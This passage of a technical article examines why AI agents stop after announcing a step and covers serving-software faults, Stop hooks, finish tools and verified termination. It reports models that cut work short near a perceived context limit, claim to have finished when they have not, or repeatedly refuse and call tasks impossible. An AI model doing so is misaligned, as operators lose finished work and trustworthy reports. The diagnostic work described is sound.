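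A member of Cursor's staff suspected a problem with the planning mode's prompt. The suggested workarounds were to leave that mode, split the plan into chunks of five to seven steps, or choose a different model. If the user had tried all three at once and the agent had then finished, nobody would have known which change helped.

### A visible countdown of remaining tokens

Information about how much of its context window is left can affect when a model stops. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize its work and hand it over, or cuts the work short. Anthropic reports that this happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens, and advises developers to hide the count where they can.

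The most detailed account of this behavior, Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), concerns an older model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls the behavior "context anxiety". The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low. Instructions at the start of the conversation did not fix this, so Cognition repeated them at the end.

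Cognition then got better results by turning on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capping each session at 200,000 tokens. The model had no more usable space than before, yet it stopped rushing to finish. This is close to a controlled experiment, since Cognition changed the apparent limit and kept the real one. However, Cognition gave no numbers, and the version with the larger window may have differed in other ways.

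A second comparison kept the harness fixed and changed the model. Anthropic had built a harness that periodically cleared Sonnet 4.5's context and started a fresh agent with notes on the work so far, because summarizing the old conversation had not been enough to stop the model from wrapping up early. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, this behavior disappeared when the company ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5. The engineer who built the later harness for long coding runs writes, more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" it.

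Both models could track their remaining tokens, which Anthropic says all Claude 4.5 models can do. Knowing the limit is therefore not enough to cause the problem. It also depends on how a model responds to the limit, which is presumably a result of its training.

The apparent token limit has the best evidence of all the proposed causes, but that evidence mostly concerns agents that summarize, hand over or cut corners. An agent that writes "I'll now run the tests" with most of its context window unused probably stopped for another reason.

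### The hypothesis about training on conversations

A broader explanation is that training on conversations teaches models to hand control back to the user. Developers train chat models on many exchanges in which the assistant replies and the user speaks next, so the end marker follows nearly every passage addressed to the user. Developers also train models toward responses that people prefer, and people may well prefer an assistant that explains its plan and checks before acting. That is good behavior when someone is there to answer, but when the same model works alone, a sentence addressed to the user could make the end marker more likely, even if the model has just written that it will take another step.

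Some evidence fits this account. Llama's end-of-turn marker closes both chat replies and finished tool runs, so the model has learned it in both settings. OpenAI links the "collaborative personality" of GPT-5-Codex to training on a mixture of long tasks and short interactive ones. Fable 5.1's change in behavior when told that nobody is watching also fits, although it shows only that an instruction can change the behavior, not which part of training produced it.

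Other evidence suggests that training on conversations can't be the whole cause. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came from the same company within a few months, but only Sonnet 4.5 strongly tended to wrap up early. The models that Wang and colleagues tested also differed widely in how often they spoke when they should have acted. All of these models had presumably learned from conversations. Developers also train agents on long tasks with tools, and a reward for finishing should discourage early stops. The balance between the two kinds of training may matter more than the presence of conversations.

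A direct test would train two copies of one model identically except for the share of conversations in the training data or the use of human preferences. Researchers would then give both copies the same long tasks and count how often each stopped after announcing its next step. None of the works cited here reports such an experiment, so the hypothesis is a conjecture. Operators cannot test it themselves, because changing the prompt does not change how the developer trained the model.

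### When a model has the information but acts differently

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent can have the information it needs and still choose the wrong action. The agent, gpt-oss-20b (the smaller of the gpt-oss models), moved through a 9×9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but no record of earlier steps, wrote out its reasoning, and chose to move left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

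The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the model's internal activity. The result is an estimate of what the model represents about its situation, which they call its belief. They also inferred from its choices how much the model seemed to value each position. The belief-action gap combines the two:

```
gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move
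```

The expected values are averages over the positions the belief allows, weighted by probability. If the best move is worth 2.0 on average and the agent picks one worth 0.5, the gap is 1.5. A gap of zero means the agent chose the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. But after reasoning, the probes' accuracy at reading the agent's position in situations they had not seen in training fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The model's actions had become more consistent with its estimated beliefs, although those beliefs had become less precise. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway.

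Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in words, the choice almost always stopped changing before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

The text still strongly influenced the model's choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model nearly always switched if it had been less than 70% confident in the move it would otherwise have made. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence was 95% or more. Direct edits to the model's internal activity had far less effect. Pushing the activity toward a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push.

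These results are only loosely relevant to agents that announce a step and stop, because the agent in the grid had four possible actions and ending its turn was not one of them. The study shows that a model can report a fact correctly and then ignore it when choosing a move, but it can't show why a model would write the right step and then take none. If anything, the inserted sentences suggest that naming an action makes the model more likely to choose it, which is the opposite of what happened in the discount run.

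The study used one small model and one grid layout. Its estimated values predicted the model's moves in new situations only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. The size of the gap before reasoning therefore rests on a weak estimate of what the model preferred.

The method could be more useful for this problem than the results. Researchers could give the same model a coding task and track, throughout its reasoning, the probability that it will end the turn instead of calling a tool. If that probability rose before the model wrote "I'll now run the tests", the announcement would be a result of a choice already made. If it rose only afterwards, the sentence would be a more likely cause of the stop.

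### Changing one condition at a time

An operator can investigate most of these causes without looking inside the model. The raw response is worth checking first for a tool call that the harness lost or could not read, because this software fault can look the same on screen as a model that stopped without making a call.

Next, the operator restores the conversation, unchanged, to the point just before the last response, disconnects the copy from live systems, and has the model generate that response again, perhaps 60 times. This takes far less compute than 60 full runs because each attempt needs only one response. If one or two copies stop, the original probably stopped by chance at a point where the model usually continues. If half of them stop, something in the conversation is making the model more likely to end its turn.

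The operator can then make one change, repeat the test and compare the counts:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Narration prompt | Remove the instruction to post plans or updates | The request and the tools |
| Unclear request | State which steps the agent should carry out, including the tests | All standing instructions |
| Expectation that a user will reply | Add that nobody is watching or able to answer | The request and the rules on permissions |
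| Long session | Start a new session with the same files and a short account of the work so far | The next step and any token display |
| Token countdown | Hide the count | The real size of the context window |

The engineer at Anthropic first tried to simplify the harness for long coding runs by cutting it back radically, but the results got worse and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time was slower but showed what each one did.

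Removing a line from the standing instructions of a restored conversation alters the beginning of the conversation. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI then drops the model's saved reasoning, which can make its answers worse. For accounts opened since August 31, 2026, Anthropic rejects such a request to Fable 5.1 or, if the developer chooses, drops the affected reasoning. When reasoning is dropped, the operator has changed both the instructions and the reasoning available to the model. One solution is to make a harmless edit at the same place in the comparison copies, so that both groups lose the same reasoning. Okcu and colleagues used a similar control, inserting neutral sentences as well as misleading ones. A neutral sentence alone changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

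A restored conversation also contains whatever the old conditions produced. If the agent has already posted 30 updates, deleting the instruction to post them leaves all 30 in place. Similarly, removing a countdown that has been visible for hours leaves its earlier readings in the conversation. For these two causes, a promising result needs to be confirmed in runs that use the new condition from the beginning.

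The number of copies needed depends on how common the stop is. If a change reduces the share of copies that stop from 30% to 10%, about 60 copies in each group give a good chance of detecting it. Detecting a reduction from 2% to 1% would take more than 2,000 in each group. This is a strong reason to start the copies just before a known stop, where the rate may be much higher than in an average part of the run.

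A suspected cause can be real even if removing it makes no difference. If the narration prompt and the countdown can each stop the agent on their own, the agent may still stop after the operator removes one of them. The operator can check for this by starting with a version of the run that rarely stops and adding one condition at a time.

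## Stops caused by the software around the model

An agent can appear to stop after announcing its next step even though the model's output was correct. Suppose that in the discount run, the model wrote "I'll now run the tests" and followed it with a correct request to run them. If the software between the model and the harness failed to recognize the request, the harness would receive only text and end the run. The developer could then spend days rewording the instructions when the fault was in that software.

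### Where a tool call can get lost

Serving software runs the model, either at a provider or on the operator's own machines. It combines the conversation and the list of tools into one text, following rules called a chat template, and the model continues that text. A parser then searches the continuation for tool calls and moves any it finds into a separate field, often named `tool_calls`. The harness usually looks for tool calls only in that field.

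An operator should therefore read the raw response before blaming the model. This means the text and all the fields as the serving software returned them, before a harness or framework has tidied them up. It is quickest to start there and work outward:

1. Did the last request succeed, and did anything come back?
2. Does the text contain a tool call that the parser missed?
3. Does the stop reason or token count show that something cut the response off?
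4. If the response contains a proper call, did the harness run it and get a result?
5. Did the harness close the run itself, for instance at a step limit?
6. Did the model receive the prompt that the harness was supposed to send?

The prompt comes last because the exact text the model received is often hard to obtain. If all six checks find nothing, it makes sense to test the model by repeating the run.

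A saved transcript may not be enough for these checks. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which rejected every request that offered tools to the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3. The harness retried, then saved "Failed to get response after multiple retries." as a message from the assistant. Counting tool calls in those transcripts would have given both models a score of 0%, although neither had run. When the researchers sent the same request through another program, llama.cpp, both models responded.

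### Tool calls that arrive as plain text

The chat template affects how the model writes a tool call, and the parser accepts only certain forms, so the two have to match. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) tested a mismatch by running Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older open model, on 200 requests from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. With the settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the server reported no errors and no tool calls, although 166 of the responses contained text in the form of a call. Replacing only the template or only the parser changed nothing. With both replaced, the server recognized calls in 196 of the 200 responses.

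When the software misses a tool call in the model's output, the log shows a successful request, an empty `tool_calls` field and a message whose text includes a tool's name and arguments. The operator can confirm the fault by running a suitable parser on the saved text. Wang and Sang did this with 100 of the original responses and recovered 97 calls, 92 of which passed the benchmark's check. The model generated nothing new, so the calls must already have been in the saved text.

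Another test is to set `tool_choice` to `required`, which instructs the server to require a tool call. If no valid call comes back, the problem is probably in the serving software. A valid call is less informative, because the server may process forced calls differently from voluntary ones.

Switching to a stronger model can make this kind of fault more misleading. Wang and Sang tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with the mismatched settings. Responses that appeared to contain a call rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest, but the server reported no calls for any of the models. An operator relying only on the server's count would have concluded that larger models were no better at using tools. Fixing the fault doesn't guarantee finished tasks. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks, the fix raised executed calls from 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to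 10, an increase that could be due to chance.

Serving programs also handle tool calls differently by default. Tang and Zheng found that vLLM, which many providers use, refused requests that included tools until the operator turned tool calling on. SGLang accepted them but returned the calls as text unless the operator had chosen a parser.

Streaming a response in small pieces can also corrupt tool calls. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a gateway (software that routes requests to several providers) that numbered the pieces wrongly, which merged separate tool calls into one invalid call. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes parsers that could produce invalid calls when one piece contained more than one token. Repeating the request several times with streaming off is a simple way to test for both faults.

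Forcing every response to be a valid tool call helps in single steps but is not a general solution. When Tang and Zheng did this, all nine of their local models made a valid call in every single-step trial. But in full runs the weaker models could no longer stop, and one reached 869 responses before the researchers cut it off.

### Prompts that reach the model damaged

Sometimes the response contains no tool call to recover because the software never gave the model a proper prompt. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. On about 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service returned 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM returned 218. In place of most of the missing calls, vLLM returned ordinary text with the stop reason `stop`.

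The main cause was a setting that vLLM did not pass to the chat template. Without that setting, the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. In other conversations, the template turned an empty message into a fragment of code in the middle of the prompt.

A third fault could affect anyone who switches models partway through a task. Kimi K2 expects the identifiers of earlier tool calls to follow a certain format. If the conversation contained identifiers from another system, the model sometimes imitated their format, and vLLM's parser then failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming the old identifiers before they reach the model.

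To find the main fault, the engineer applied the chat template separately and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface that adds no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model could make the calls when given the right prompt. After the repairs, vLLM returned about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007).

With a hosted model, the operator usually can't see the finished prompt, but can compare its expected length with the `prompt_tokens` figure in the response. *AgentProv* (2026), a paper on auditing providers, made this comparison for nine third-party services and found extra tokens in five, which suggests that those providers had added text. In three of the five, the excess was only about one token, which a small formatting difference might also explain.

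### Empty, truncated and blocked responses

A post on Google's developer forum, *Intermittent "STOP" without tool_calls in gemini-2.5-flash using LangChain*, describes an empty response. The user sent Gemini 2.5 Flash a question and a set of tools through LangChain, a framework for building agents. The response had the stop reason `STOP` but contained no text or tool calls. The same question worked at other times.

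The post does not establish a cause. The record lists 1,440 input tokens, 0 output tokens and a total of 1,440, so there is no sign of a lost call or hidden reasoning, and it doesn't report a safety block. But these fields had passed through LangChain, so the next test would be to send the request directly to Google several times.

Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* explains two similar failures in Fireworks' service for Kimi K2.5. In the first, the model occasionally produced an end marker while it was still reasoning about a tool call. Users received some reasoning but no call, with the stop reason `stop` or `length`. Fireworks fixed this by blocking end markers during the reasoning, and says Moonshot's service has a similar safeguard. This fault is hard to assign to the model or the software alone, because the model produces the marker but a provider can block it.

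The second failure came from heavy traffic on launch day. Fireworks' gateway should have returned the error code for a rate limit, but it returned the code for success with an empty body, so programs that would have retried after an error did nothing. There was no stop reason to read because there was no response from the model. Pandey and Singh call such faults silent because monitoring that counts error codes misses them.

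Some harnesses replace an empty final response with the model's previous message, which hides the empty response. If that message was "I'll now run the tests", the model also appears to have stopped without running them.

A response that hits the token limit is easier to identify, from its stop reason (`length` at some providers) and an output token count that matches the limit. The operator may not have chosen this limit, because providers apply different defaults when a request doesn't set one. Reasoning can use up all the available tokens before the model makes the tool call. Wang and Sang had to turn reasoning off in one family of models for this reason.

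A safety classifier, a separate system that screens requests and responses, can also leave the harness with an empty or partial message. This shows up in the stop reason, such as Anthropic's `refusal`, or in a field that records why the provider blocked the request. The classifier may have been right, so the operator should review the block rather than have the harness reword the request until it passes.

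### Calls that never get a result

In other cases, the response contains a correct tool call with the right stop reason, but nothing follows. The harness may be waiting for a person to approve the call. If so, the log may show an unanswered permission request, and the command will not have started.

If the command did start, the tool may be stuck. A Cursor user reported in *Tools getting stuck* that the agent could reply normally but froze whenever it tried to search, read or edit files. A reply called this a "known class of issues" and suggested looking for errors in the developer console, trying an empty project and killing Cursor's shell process. If the agent continues after the process is gone, the model was probably waiting for a result.

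More detailed tool results make these cases easier to diagnose. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that returns the command, its status, exit code, output and error text. If a timeout interrupts the command, the harness also returns any partial output it can recover. An operator could then see whether a test run was still advancing or had stopped to wait for an answer to a question.

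Voice agents can also stall after a tool call. In an ordinary agent loop, the request that returns a tool result also prompts the next response. With a realtime interface, which keeps a connection open for continuous speech, the software may need to ask for that response separately, and the agent can stall if it doesn't.

A user of LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, reported a case with xAI's realtime model. The agent of royibernthal, in *Agent didn't followup after tool call*, said it would do something, called the tool and then went silent. It did the same each time the user prompted it. Other users offered three explanations:

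- LiveKit did not automatically start another turn after the tool result with this model. The suggested remedy was to call `generate_reply()` explicitly.
- The agent had reached a limit on tool steps. The person who suggested this withdrew it because LiveKit had already fixed that fault and the log showed no sign of the limit.
- LiveKit had started the reply but aborted it because it detected an interruption. Some lines in the log supported this.

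When the agent went silent again, the log contained complete replies that the user never heard, and the suggested interruption-recovery code had not run. The model had evidently answered that time, so the fault was probably in the audio. Nobody in the thread established the cause of either incident.

### A diagnostic table

The rows below follow the order of the six checks.

| Symptom | Raw field to inspect | Likely cause | Confirming test |
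|---|---|---|---|
| Success code, but no message | Response body | The gateway hid an overload or other error | Retry when traffic is lower |
| Empty message with a normal stop | Output token count | Generation ended at once | Repeat the request without the framework |
| Text that looks like a tool call | Message text and `tool_calls` | The parser and template do not match | Run a suitable parser over the saved text |
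| Reasoning, but no answer or call | Reasoning text and stop reason | An end marker or the token limit interrupted the reasoning | Raise the limit, then try a provider that blocks early end markers |
| Message or call breaks off | `length` or `max_tokens` | Token limit | Repeat with a higher limit |
| Blank or partial message | `refusal` or block reason | Safety classifier | Read the provider's explanation of the block |
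| Tool call, but no command started | Permission events | Unanswered prompt | Answer it and see whether the run resumes |
| Command started, but no result | Process list and tool output | Hung tool | Run the same command by hand in a copy |
| Harness reports a limit | Result of the whole run | Step limit | Continue a copy with a higher limit |
| Voice agent goes silent after a tool | Events after the tool result | No new turn, an aborted reply or lost audio | Request a reply explicitly |
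| Promise, with every field normal | Finished prompt or `prompt_tokens` | Damaged prompt, or the model itself | Build the prompt by hand and compare several responses |

### The same model at different providers

*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that users had no easy way to check this. Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier, which supplied the test requests in the vLLM case, is the most systematic check described here. It sends the same conversations and tool definitions to another provider, then compares the stop reasons and tool calls with stored results from Moonshot's service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*).

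The verifier scores whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service, and whether its calls are valid. In the vLLM engineer's final test, the model called a tool on about 85% of the requests where it should have, and 76% of its calls were valid. Many of the invalid calls were to tools that weren't available in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting what the model can generate. Responses vary between attempts, so even two identical installations would probably differ on some requests.

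Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader version with six checks, including ones for tool calls, long outputs and coding tasks. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot reports widespread differences between its service and other providers', but the announcement doesn't give figures for individual providers. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits if users distrust its competitors.

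A more recent comparison, Jess Wang's *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents* (2026), found no clear difference in quality between web pages that agents built through the two providers. The pages' visual similarity scores differed by 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.058 to +0.054. The comparison tested finished pages, so it could have missed differences in tool calling that the agents recovered from.

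An operator who suspects a provider of causing a stop can send the run's last request perhaps 50 times to that provider and 50 times to the model's developer, with the same settings. If the tool call appears far more often in one set of responses, the model alone can't explain the stop.

### Execution-level and decision-level failures

Researchers who classify failures automatically also face the problem of distinguishing the model's failures from those of its software. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on seven benchmarks through a shared harness and divided the failures into two groups. Execution-level failures are timeouts, step limits and an overflowing context window. Decision-level failures are output that the harness cannot parse, calls to missing tools, calls with invalid arguments, and poor reasoning. A language model labeled each failure using the log, the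 error message and the evaluation of the result.

The paper reports each category as a share of all failure labels, without raw counts, and one failed run can have several labels. For the four models examined most closely, timeouts and context overflow each made up less than 5% of labels. Most runs were limited to 20 steps, and step limits accounted for 32.4% of labels for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Poor reasoning was the largest category for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, for which parsing failures were the largest at 37.8%.

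Counting parsing failures as decisions by the model is questionable, because a mismatched parser or template can often cause them. In the paper's own results, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3% when the researchers switched it from a text format to structured tool calls, and they attribute most of the gain to fewer parsing failures. Operators would do better to record these failures separately until someone has read the raw response.

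Execution-level labels can also miss the underlying cause of a stop. In one run, an agent was asked to name the richest person in China according to Forbes. The Forbes site repeatedly blocked access to its pages, and the agent reached its 20-step limit with a wrong answer. With saved copies of the relevant pages, the same model answered correctly in five steps. The step limit ended the first run, but raising it would not have given the agent access to the pages.

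The harness can determine whether a failure happens. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same question and search tools in two harnesses. In BFCL's original harness, where a text-only response ends the run, the model answered "I do not know" after three of its 20 steps. In the shared harness, which accepts an answer only through a call to `final_answer`, it found the correct answer in five steps, or eight when the search results came without excerpts. The harnesses also differed in their instructions, memory handling and required answer format, so the comparison can't show how much the ending rule contributed.

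## Keeping an agent working until the task is done

If the raw response is intact and the agent still stops early, the operator can change its instructions, have the harness restart it, or let the run end only after a test passes. Instructions take almost no work to write, but the agent may not follow them. A test takes more work to set up, but it can keep the run open when the agent wrongly claims to have finished.

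### Instructions that discourage early stops

Anthropic supplies two blocks of text for Fable 5.1, one about finishing the work and one about the work's scope. It recommends both, but says the finishing block achieves most of the effect alone. Much of that effect comes from the block's opening, which tells the model that the user is absent, so Anthropic advises developers not to reword that opening.

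The model must then check its last paragraph before ending its turn. If the paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise of work not yet done, the model should do that work immediately. In the discount run, the last paragraph was "I'll now run the tests", so a model that followed the instruction would have requested the tests.

The instructions also list the few good reasons to stop, and OpenAI gives a similar list for GPT-6.2. Both companies want the agent to stop before a destructive action, when the scope of the task would change significantly, or when it needs something only the user can provide. An agent ordered never to stop would keep going in those situations too.

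A short version for the discount run might read:

```
The developer is asleep and cannot answer questions before 9 a.m.
Before you end your turn, reread your last paragraph. If it promises
or proposes work that the request covers, do that work now.
Stop only if the fix is done and tested, the next step would destroy
data or go beyond the request, or you need access you do not have.
```

The text adds little to the cost of a run, but it can also suppress useful questions about ambiguous requests, as Anthropic warns about its own block. Suppose the shop has both discount codes and loyalty discounts, and the developer wrote only "stop discounts from stacking". The agent might guess which combinations to forbid and spend the night building the wrong rule.

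Anthropic's block about scope partly makes up for this. If a question comes up, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It should then state an assumption and continue, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. OpenAI suggests a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask a question and keep working on other parts of the task while it waits. If someone can answer during the run, the operator should say so in the instructions.

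Neither company reports how often its model stopped with and without the new text. Operators can measure the effect on their own tasks by repeating the last response, as described earlier. OpenAI also says a higher reasoning setting can help the model keep working through its final checks.

### Continuation messages

If the agent stops anyway, the harness can send the "continue" that a person would have typed. a3s_code_core's *Agent Loop Implementation*, the source code of an agent framework, does this by default. When a response contains no tool call and looks unfinished, the harness adds a continuation message, up to three times per run.

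The harness checks a response's wording for signs that it is unfinished. It flags empty responses, short lines that end in a colon, comma or ellipsis, and any text that contains one of 15 phrases, such as "i'll " or "let me ". This would catch "I'll now run the tests", but also a finished report that ends "Let me know if you have questions." It would also flag "The fix is now in place", because "now i" is one of the phrases. "Running the tests now." contains none of the phrases, so it would end the run.

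A false alarm adds one request if the agent only repeats that it has finished, but it could add more if the agent looks for something else to change.

Inspect, a framework for testing models, relies on a tool call rather than on wording. Its standard agent must call a tool named `submit()` to finish, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*. Whenever a response contains no tool call, Inspect by default sends a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." The rest instructs the model to call `submit()` if it believes the task is complete.

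These messages don't always get the agent working again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* covers 6,390 runs in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each. The harness sent a similar message after every response without a tool call. Three of the models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their responses. In a sample of tasks that no model solved, these three often wrote that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. The repeated messages used up tokens and cluttered the context window, which may have worsened the models' performance. The nine models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, and each developer's newest model rarely gave up in this way.

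How far three messages go depends on how often the agent stops. In the 200-step example from earlier, the agent stops wrongly once per run on average. If the stops are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. If every message also works, a run with three messages available gets through as long as it has no more than three stops:

P(at most 3 stops) ≈ e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.98

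| Messages allowed | Runs that get through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

Fewer runs finish if some messages fail. If each message has only a 50% chance of restarting the agent, and failed messages count toward the limit of three, about 79% of runs finish. A 500-step run stops 2.5 times on average, so three messages are enough for only 76% of these runs even if every message works. If the risk is uneven, as in the earlier mix of risk-free runs and runs with a 1% risk per step, the share of 200-step runs that finish with three working messages falls from 98% to 93%.

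### Finish tools

With a finish tool such as Inspect's `submit()`, the agent signals explicitly that it is done, so the harness doesn't have to infer this from a text-only response. The harness can also check the answer when it is submitted. Inspect can score each submission and let the agent try again if it is wrong, although it allows only one attempt by default. In an evaluation, the harness often has the correct answer to compare with. An operator with a real task usually doesn't, and needs another check, such as a test suite.

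If the harness accepts submissions without checking them, the agent can still finish too early, as it did in 71% of the unsuccessful BABA-Bench runs. If the harness accepts only correct answers, an agent that refuses the task may be unable to end the run. One model in the institute's transcripts often refused its task by calling the submit tool with an apology, which the harness rejected as a wrong answer, so the run continued. About 30% of this model's runs reached roughly 800 messages, nearly all of them refusals. Over 710 attempts, the model called the submit tool about 60,000 times.

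The runs ended only because the institute had also set a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A finish tool with a second option, such as `status: blocked`, would have let the agent report the refusal once.

### Checks that block the end of a turn

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an operator can attach a script called a Stop hook. The harness runs it each time the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic, a hook that blocks the stop also supplies a reason, which the agent receives as an explanation of why it should continue. A hook for the discount run could be:

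```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! npm test >&2; then
  echo "The shop's tests fail. Find the cause and fix it." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

When the agent writes "I'll now run the tests" and ends its response, this script runs the tests. If they pass, the turn ends. If they fail, the agent gets the error output and continues working.

The number in `exit 2` is an exit code, which a program uses to report its outcome. Claude Code stops the turn from ending when the hook returns 2. Test programs commonly return 1 when a test fails, so if the developer registered `npm test` directly as the hook, Claude Code would show an error and let the turn end.

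A hook that always blocks could keep the agent running forever. Claude Code therefore lets the turn end anyway once a Stop hook has blocked eight consecutive attempts to stop and the agent has used no tools between them. Each tool call resets the count, so an agent can recover from any number of separate stops in a long run. But an agent that reruns the same failing test before each attempt to stop will never reach the limit.

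Claude Code also passes the script a value showing whether the agent is still working because of an earlier block. Anthropic advises scripts to check this value and exit early if it is true. This ends the loop quickly, but the script blocks only once, so the agent can stop the next time even if the tests still fail. A script that counts its own blocks and lets the agent stop after perhaps five can block more than once without looping forever. The run still needs a separate limit on time or spending.

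Stop hooks also don't run when an API error ends the turn. And they can interrupt a legitimate wait, such as when the agent has started a long test in the background and ended its turn to wait for the result. Claude Code gives the hook's script a list of background tasks so that it can allow for such waits.

The `/goal` command replaces the script with a model. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and after each turn a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation. Anthropic lists three possible verdicts. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the small model's reason as guidance. The goal ends as achieved if the condition is met, or as failed if it is impossible.

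To prevent an endless exchange, Claude Code hands control back to the user if the agent goes several turns in a row without using a tool. The user can also add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The evaluator judges from the conversation whether 20 turns have passed, so this isn't a hard limit.

Anthropic says the evaluator's own cost is typically negligible, so most of the expense comes from the extra turns it causes. The evaluator's main weakness is that it can't run commands or open files. If the agent edits the code after the tests pass, the evaluator may accept the outdated result. An experimental hook starts a second agent that can inspect the files and run the tests itself, but Anthropic recommends scripts for production work.

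A goal also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so the run can still stall at an unanswered permission request.

### Evidence-carrying termination

A test suite works for code, but many tasks end in an answer that no existing test covers. For these tasks, *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, which lets the agent finish only if it submits a certificate linking every required part of its answer to recorded tool results.

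Suppose the developer asks how much money the shop refunded in March. The agent finds two batches of refunds and submits this claim:

```
answer field: refunds_march
value:        1240
evidence:     call_07, call_09
operation:    sum
```

A program called the verifier compares the certificate with a contract and a ledger. The contract, which the agent does not write, lists the required answers, the subjects and dates they must cover, and the calculations allowed. The ledger holds a receipt for each tool call, showing what the agent requested, what came back, whether the call succeeded and what the data covered. The verifier then checks four things in order:

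1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger. It contains digests of both, which are short codes that change if the underlying record changes.
2. Every required answer is present, with no forbidden extras.
3. Each cited tool call exists, succeeded, and covers the right subject and dates.
4. The contract allows the calculation, and repeating it gives the same value, within any permitted tolerance.

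If `call_09` had returned April's refunds, the certificate would fail at step 3. If the two batches added up to 1,420, it would fail at step 4. In either case the agent has to continue, and the verifier returns a code that identifies the reason. The agent also has to continue if the verifier has an internal error. The verifier contains no language model, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

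Liu first tested the verifier on 288 saved situations with planted faults, such as a missing answer or a result from the wrong date. The verifier accepted none, while a completion critic that Liu took from another agent's code accepted 252. Liu acknowledges that this test favored the verifier because the faults matched the rules it was built to enforce.

The second experiment let agents continue after a rejection. It used 24 held-out tasks, meaning tasks kept out of development. Each task started once from a finished state and once from an unfinished state that the agent could still repair. Liu ran every combination three times with each of four ways of deciding when to stop, 576 runs in total. The main analysis leaves out two tasks that tested the limits of what the verifier can trust. The other 22 give each method 66 runs from an unfinished state and 66 from a finished one:

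| Method | Stopped early without support (of 66) | Kept finished work open (of 66) | Reached a supported answer (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Existing critic with its controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The main comparison is with the controller, the software that normally surrounds the critic and can try once to recover a stuck run. The certificate requirement reduced premature terminations from 40 to 0, a drop of 61 percentage points (95% interval 41 to 79). Supported answers rose only from 92 to 97, and the interval for that difference was 0 to 9 points. The verifier's main effect was to keep unfinished work from passing as finished, and it did little to get more work done. That still helps an operator who needs to know which results to trust.

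Each run allowed only four decisions and three additional tool calls, so some agents might have finished with higher limits. In 18 of the 66 unfinished cases, the agent successfully carried out a recovery step, and 17 of those runs then reached a supported answer.

The method used on average 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds of model time per run than the controller. The estimated extra cost was $0.00246 per run, or about $25 for 10,000 runs. These tasks were short, and each extra request would cost more in a long coding session because it would resend a large conversation. The figures also exclude the work of writing the contracts.

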